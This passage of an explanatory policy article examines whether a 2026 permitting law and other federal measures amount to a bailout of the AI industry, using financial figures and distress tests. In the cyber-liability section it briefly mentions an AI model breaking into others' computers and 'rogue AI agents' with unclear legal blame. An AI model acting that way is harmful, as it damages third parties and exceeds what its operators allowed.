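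Block takes a more precise test from the Justice Department's rules on mergers with failing companies. A company is in distress if it probably can't meet its financial obligations in the near future. There must be reasonable evidence that it would fail without help, but its collapse need not be imminent. If a company doesn't meet this test, Block writes, the help is "not a bailout but a different form of government subsidy".

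Gyauch-Lewis seemed unsure about this as recently as August. In The American Prospect's *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* (2026), he and Jeff Hauser wrote that "we don't know when the industry will need the support" and that the industry might last until the next Democratic president. They treated a bailout as a future event. Conditions could have worsened by November, but showing that would require separate evidence.

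The critics' charge could hold even if only the weaker AI companies were in trouble. Block describes the savings and loan rescue as industry-wide, although many thrifts stayed healthy through the crisis, because any thrift could get help if it needed it. Scherer's definition of the AI industry includes Google and Microsoft as well as smaller companies that rent out computing power and the investment funds that lend to them.

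They can also argue that some bailouts come before an industry is in trouble. Block's best example is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited what the nuclear power industry would pay after an accident. Companies had to buy $60 million of private insurance, and the government covered up to $500 million more. If damages exceeded the combined $560 million, victims could not recover the excess. The industry wasn't collapsing, but its executives had told Congress that they would not build reactors without protection from a ruinous loss. Block calls this a "prospective" bailout.

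A year before the Act, the AI Now Institute's *You May Already Be Bailing Out the AI Business* argued that public funds and regulatory changes would protect AI companies "in the event of a private sector pullback".

But the Act doesn't insure AI companies against the losses most likely to ruin them. It doesn't cover a fall in demand for AI or help a company borrow when investors stop lending. Cheaper power wouldn't make up for either. At an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour, electricity for a 1,000-megawatt data center running all year would cost about $525 million. A 10% drop in the price would save the owner about $53 million a year on a site that may have cost $40 billion.

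Speed could matter much more than price. Suppose a company has borrowed $20 billion at 8% to build a data center. It owes $1.6 billion a year in interest, even if the building has no power and earns nothing. If the Act ended a two-year delay to the company's pipeline, it could save the company from default. This is probably the critics' best example of how a permitting law could rescue a company, but it applies only to projects whose power depends on a contested federal approval, which seem to be a small minority.

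### Bailout, subsidy or favor?

| | What the government is doing | Must the company be in trouble? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bailout | trying to prevent a company's failure | yes, or exposed to a ruinous loss | Chrysler's loan guarantees |
| Incentive subsidy | paying for or rewarding an activity it wants | no | tax credit for research |
| Favor to industry | changing a rule in a way that companies requested | no | easier permits for gas pipelines |

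A favor is also a covert bailout if the government grants it to keep struggling companies from failing. The same pipeline rule could therefore be a favor to Google and a rescue for an indebted data center company, and only the rescue would fit Block's definition.

The word "bailout" also has political force. *A Framework for Bailout Regulation* (Casey and Posner, 2016) notes that it became "a term of abuse" after the 2008 financial crisis. That makes it useful in a campaign against a bill, but the charge fails if AI companies turn out to be financially healthy, even if Congress weakened environmental protections to please them.

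Favors to healthy companies can be harder to defend than bailouts. Block starts with a presumption against rescuing any company but accepts that a rescue may sometimes serve the public, for example when a bank's failure would bring down other banks. That justification doesn't apply to helping a company that would have survived anyway.

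## Is the AI industry in financial trouble, and what other federal help does it get?

The AI industry as a whole does not look close to collapse. Its largest companies can still raise huge sums, although several of them now spend more cash than they bring in, and some smaller data center builders are finding it harder to borrow. A few other federal measures come closer to a bailout than the Act does because they affect how companies raise money, but most of these measures help companies that would survive without them.

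### Companies that develop AI models

Shares in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began trading on November 19, the day the Senate passed the bill. The initial public offering was the largest on record. Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that it had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. Technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic closes US$ 93.5 billion IPO and shares fall 8.5%* (2026).

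The private sale is weaker evidence of financial health than the public one. Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share* notes that the buyers included Google, Nvidia and AMD, which also supply Anthropic's computing equipment. A supplier may invest in a big customer partly to keep its own sales growing. But other investors put in most of the money.

Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter, more than 12 times the figure a year earlier. Its prospectus also showed a loss of about $80 billion (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing pairs explosive growth with an $80B loss*). Most of that loss was accounting-related, according to Radar Digital. A company can report such a loss without spending the money, for example when securities it has promised to investors rise in value.

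OpenAI's finances are harder to judge because investors can't yet read a prospectus for it, as they can for Anthropic. It has filed confidentially for a stock offering, which will probably take place in 2027, according to the Milwaukee Sun. OpenAI also relies on the credit of a supplier, Nvidia, which is backing the buildings behind an OpenAI data center in Ohio to the value of $105 billion, according to The Next Web's *The SEC staff agreed data centre securitisation sits outside Dodd-Frank risk retention*.

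Support on that scale suggests lenders want more than OpenAI's own promise to pay. If investors lost interest in AI before the offering, OpenAI could struggle to pay for its planned computing, which makes it a better example for the critics than Anthropic. But relying on a partner's credit doesn't by itself meet Block's test of distress.

Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer also point to November's fall in AI stocks. Investors had several reasons to worry that month, including the backlash against AI in the midterms, the departure of Nvidia's chief executive and rising interest rates. Anthropic's shares fell 8.5% on their second day of trading, but the company had just sold them above the $70–78 range it had told investors to expect. Falling share prices make it more expensive for a company to raise money but don't by themselves stop it from paying its bills.

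### Cloud companies

The largest cloud companies, or hyperscalers, are profitable but have begun to spend more cash than their operations bring in. In the quarter that ended in September, Amazon's operations brought in $42.4 billion in cash, but the company spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment, a gap of about $35 billion. The gap at Alphabet, Google's parent, was $9.1 billion. *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026) reports these figures and a smaller shortfall at Oracle.

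They are borrowing to cover the difference. Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, gives these totals for the year through late November:

| Company | Debt issued in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | about $99 billion |
| Alphabet | about $80 billion |
| Meta | $25 billion |
| Oracle | $25 billion |
| Microsoft | none |

Brill, who manages bonds for the investment firm Invesco, is fairly optimistic, though Invesco's funds may own some of this debt. Since the end of 2024, the hyperscalers' debt has grown by $365 billion, while their yearly earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation have grown by $323 billion. In principle, they could repay the new debt with a little over a year of the extra earnings. But this measure of earnings leaves out the falling value of chips and buildings, one of the largest costs of owning a data center.

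Brill expects the companies' combined cash shortfall to reach about $200 billion in 2027 and disappear by 2029. That forecast depends on spending growing more slowly and on customers buying the new computing capacity.

These shortfalls are mostly a choice. Amazon could have closed its third-quarter gap by cutting its spending on property and equipment by 45%. Chrysler had no comparable option in 1979, because its cars weren't bringing in enough money. But long-term commitments make it harder for cloud companies to cut spending, and many of those commitments don't appear on their balance sheets as debt.

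In November the Federal Reserve published its first detailed look at data center borrowing. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the obligations of seven companies: Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle.

| Obligation | Amount | When the company must pay |
|---|---|---|
| Debt on balance sheets | about $800 billion | on a fixed schedule |
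| Leases that have not started | over $1 trillion | after each lease begins |
| Purchase contracts and guarantees | over $2 trillion | contracts: even if it doesn't use the service; guarantees: if the asset loses too much value |

The Fed warned against simply adding these amounts to the debt, because it counted rent due in 15 years at the same value as rent due next year and the companies may never have to pay on some of the guarantees. The Bank of England used a similar approach and put the hyperscalers' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026).

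### Builders that depend on debt

Smaller data center developers and the "neocloud" companies that rent out AI chips look much more vulnerable. A typical developer signs a long lease with a large technology company, then uses the promised rent to get a construction loan. The lender relies more on the tenant's credit than on the developer's. Chip makers provide similar support by agreeing to cover the difference if the resale price of chips used as collateral falls below a guaranteed minimum.

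This arrangement lets a small company build something it could not finance alone, but leaves it exposed to higher interest rates. Suppose a developer owes $10 billion at 7% and earns $900 million a year in rent after running costs. It pays $700 million in interest and keeps $200 million. If it has to refinance at 9%, its interest rises to $900 million a year, leaving nothing to repay the loan.

Lenders have already become more cautious. The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets* reports that CleanSpark, which is building a data center for Meta, had to offer investors big concessions to get financing. MarketWatch's *Data centers run on debt* (2026) reported on November 6 that AI borrowers had to pay higher interest rates to sell all their bonds. Brill noted that investors increasingly prefer finished data centers to construction sites and want faster repayment.

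The total is growing quickly anyway. By October, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Such debt made up about 31% of the bonds issued in 2026 by financially strong companies outside the financial industry, up from less than 6% in 2023.

Some of these builders are probably in distress under Block's definition, or soon will be. But CleanSpark's concessions suggest that lenders are still imposing the "market discipline" that Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer think the Act removes. If lenders expected the federal government to cover their losses, they would have had less reason to demand such tough terms.

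### What a bust would hit

A bust would begin with lower spending on construction and equipment, which would hurt data center developers and chip makers first. The Bank of England says that AI investment supports global growth, according to EconoTimes, so a sharp cut would also affect the economy outside the industry.

Losses on the debt could spread further. Bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier debt, and pension funds hold some of the rest. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, developers, private lenders and utilities involved in the buildout. Much of that exposure is to companies such as Amazon that could absorb large losses. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that the Fed called the banking system sound and resilient.

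Fed Governor Michael Barr worried that investors wouldn't know who held the risk and might then sell everything connected to AI, including the debt of healthy companies. EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026) adds his warning that off-balance-sheet commitments had grown faster than recorded debt. In a small survey in September and October, 87% of 23 financial professionals named AI as a leading risk to financial stability, up from 50% in the spring.

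The Fed compared the buildout with the telecom boom of the late 1990s. When that boom ended, the government let large companies such as WorldCom and Global Crossing go bankrupt, and other companies later used much of their fiber-optic cable. In an AI bust, companies could likewise go bankrupt and new owners could buy their data centers cheaply. Pressure for a rescue would be much greater if banks or life insurers started to fail. In that case, the government might rescue the lenders and still let the AI companies' shareholders lose everything.

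### Easier rules for data center bonds

Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer's strongest example of other help for the industry's finances is a decision on securitization by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. In securitization, a company moves data centers into a separate entity that sells bonds and repays them from the centers' income.

The law firm Latham & Watkins asked SEC staff whether such bonds are "asset-backed securities" under the main law on securities trading. On July 29, 2026, six days later, the staff agreed that they are not. News reports in August described this as an exemption. According to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Letter Delivers Regulatory Clarity for Data Center Securitizations* (2026), the sellers of these bonds no longer need to follow several rules that they had followed voluntarily:

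- keep at least 5% of the risk themselves
- avoid certain conflicts of interest with investors, such as betting against the bonds
- publish some information about repurchases and outside checks of the assets

The 5% rule came from the financial reforms that followed the 2008 crisis, before which lenders had sold badly underwritten mortgages to investors. A seller that keeps part of the risk has a reason to avoid bad loans.

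The staff's official reason was that, by law, an asset-backed security depends on a "self-liquidating" asset, meaning one that turns into cash within a limited time. A mortgage ends when the borrower repays it, but a data center still exists after its owner repays the bonds. This is a reasonable reading of the law, but it doesn't settle whether buyers of data center bonds need the same protection as buyers of mortgage bonds.

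The immediate effect may be small because owners already keep far more than 5% of the risk. They usually borrow no more than 70% of a data center's appraised value, according to The Next Web. If an owner borrows $7 billion against data centers worth $10 billion and their value falls 40%, the owner loses its entire $3 billion stake and the bondholders lose $1 billion. Bondholders usually can't demand that shortfall from the parent company.

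An Orrick lawyer told CNBC that the SEC's decision lets sellers reduce their own stake over time. *SEC Exempts Data-Center Bonds From Key Securitization Rules* (Trapanick and Carpenter, 2026) reported that the change could lead to more debt sales. If the owner in the example had borrowed $9 billion, the same fall in value would cost bondholders $3 billion.

Data center owners get cheaper and more flexible financing, and Latham & Watkins, which has advised on nearly all of these deals, may get more business. The Treasury pays nothing. Bond buyers could lose money, and if enough of them do, the losses could hurt the wider financial system.

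Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer are right that the decision makes AI-linked debt easier to package and sell. But it covers a fairly small market. Just over $50 billion of these bonds were issued between 2018 and July 2026, compared with more than $680 billion of computing debt by October 2026. The staff's letter has no legal force and doesn't mention chips, which lose value much faster than buildings. Alston & Bird's *SEC Releases Guidance on Data Center Securitizations* (2026) cautions that bonds backed by a mortgage on a single property still need separate analysis.

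### Less liability for cybersecurity incidents

On November 12, officials from President Trump's AI task force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months, and possibly longer. An administration official told Bloomberg that existing standards might be outdated and discourage companies from sharing information, according to *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026).

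The relief would go to companies that voluntarily report weaknesses and incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a newsletter from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies. A hospital or bank that suffers an AI-driven attack could benefit, as could an AI developer whose model broke into someone else's computers.

This was a recommendation about penalties from regulators, though Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer call it a "new rule" that protects AI developers from damages. Victims could apparently still sue.

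Aviation has a similar system. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report accidental violations, because the reports help prevent crashes. If the AI version works, agencies will hear about attacks sooner. The downside for the public is weaker deterrence, since a careless company could avoid a fine by reporting an incident that regulators would have discovered anyway.

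The change also fits poorly with the administration's earlier policy. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October the White House preferred lawsuits to new rules as a way to keep AI safe, although experts doubted that existing law covered rogue AI agents. If the government relies on liability instead of rules and then loosens liability too, it gives up much of its influence.

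A separate Senate proposal would go further by limiting technology companies' liability and states' power to enforce the law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, opposed it in *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*. A permanent limit on what victims could recover would resemble the Price-Anderson Act's protection for nuclear companies. The November 12 measure is much weaker and doesn't help an AI company repay its lenders.

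### Government contracts and tax breaks

Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer also count federal contracts as part of the rescue. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, saying it wanted to use advanced AI for national security. The companies gain revenue and a prestigious customer, and the service may or may not be worth what taxpayers pay for it.

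These contracts are too small to rescue a large developer. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averaged about $185 million a day, so the maximum value of its contract was roughly one day's revenue. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also each offered federal agencies a year of access to their chatbots for $1, presumably hoping that agencies would later pay full price.

A contract could still be a disguised bailout if the government bought computing it didn't need, or paid far too much, to keep a supplier in business. Critics would need evidence about particular contracts to show that.

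Tax breaks involve much more money. In July 2025 Congress permanently restored a rule that lets any business deduct the full cost of new equipment in the first year. A profitable company that buys $10 billion of chips pays about $1.7 billion less tax that year than under the ordinary schedule. It pays that money back over the next five years because it has no deductions left for those chips. In effect, the Treasury gives it an interest-free loan. The official aim was to encourage investment across the economy.

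The rule helps Amazon and Google far more than a company that is losing money, because a company without taxable profits has no tax to postpone. It therefore subsidizes the buildout generously but does little to save the companies most likely to fail.

### The loan for Three Mile Island

In November 2025 the Department of Energy lent Constellation Energy $1 billion to help restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor closed in 2019 and is next to the one that partly melted down in 1979. Microsoft had agreed in 2024 to buy power from the restarted reactor for 20 years, to match the electricity its data centers use. The department said the restart would provide affordable, reliable power and strengthen the grid.

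The loan gives Constellation cheaper financing and Microsoft a more certain source of power. If the interest rate is one percentage point below what a private lender would charge, the subsidy is worth about $10 million a year. Taxpayers also carry some risk of default, though the department said a guarantee from Constellation protected them. Other customers on the regional grid could benefit from 835 megawatts of additional supply.

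This is the most direct help of the four measures because the government lent money. But Constellation is a large, profitable company that had announced the restart more than a year before it received the loan. Microsoft is the only major hyperscaler on Brill's list that issued no debt in 2026. The loan looks more like a subsidy to encourage nuclear power than a rescue like Chrysler's.

### Which measures come closest to a bailout?

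The AI Now Institute argues that the government has already started to bail out the AI industry, and wants the government to make clear that it won't tolerate a bailout. The institute's evidence includes federal investment in AI companies, tax subsidies, the Three Mile Island loan, faster government adoption of AI, and help with sales abroad. Most of these don't fit the institute's own definition of a bailout, because governments often promote industries that are in no danger of collapse.

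Direct investment can come much closer to a bailout. In August 2025 the government agreed to take about 10% of the chip maker Intel in exchange for $8.9 billion in grants it had already awarded. Intel had lost almost $19 billion the year before. The deal looks at least partly like a rescue, although Intel's problems came mainly from falling behind other chip makers, not from a collapse in AI spending.

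The SEC decision comes closer to a bailout than the Act does, because it applies specifically to data centers and makes borrowing easier, which is what an indebted builder most needs. But it can't help a builder that has no finished data center to offer investors. The loan resembles a bailout more in form, because it puts public money at risk. Neither the decision nor the loan was clearly meant to save a company from failure.

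The AI Now Institute has a better argument about the future. Each new loan, contract or investment gives the government a larger stake in the industry's success, which could make a later rescue harder to refuse. A loan from the support program under Executive Order 14318 would be an overt bailout if it went to a data center builder that private lenders had turned away and that would otherwise default.
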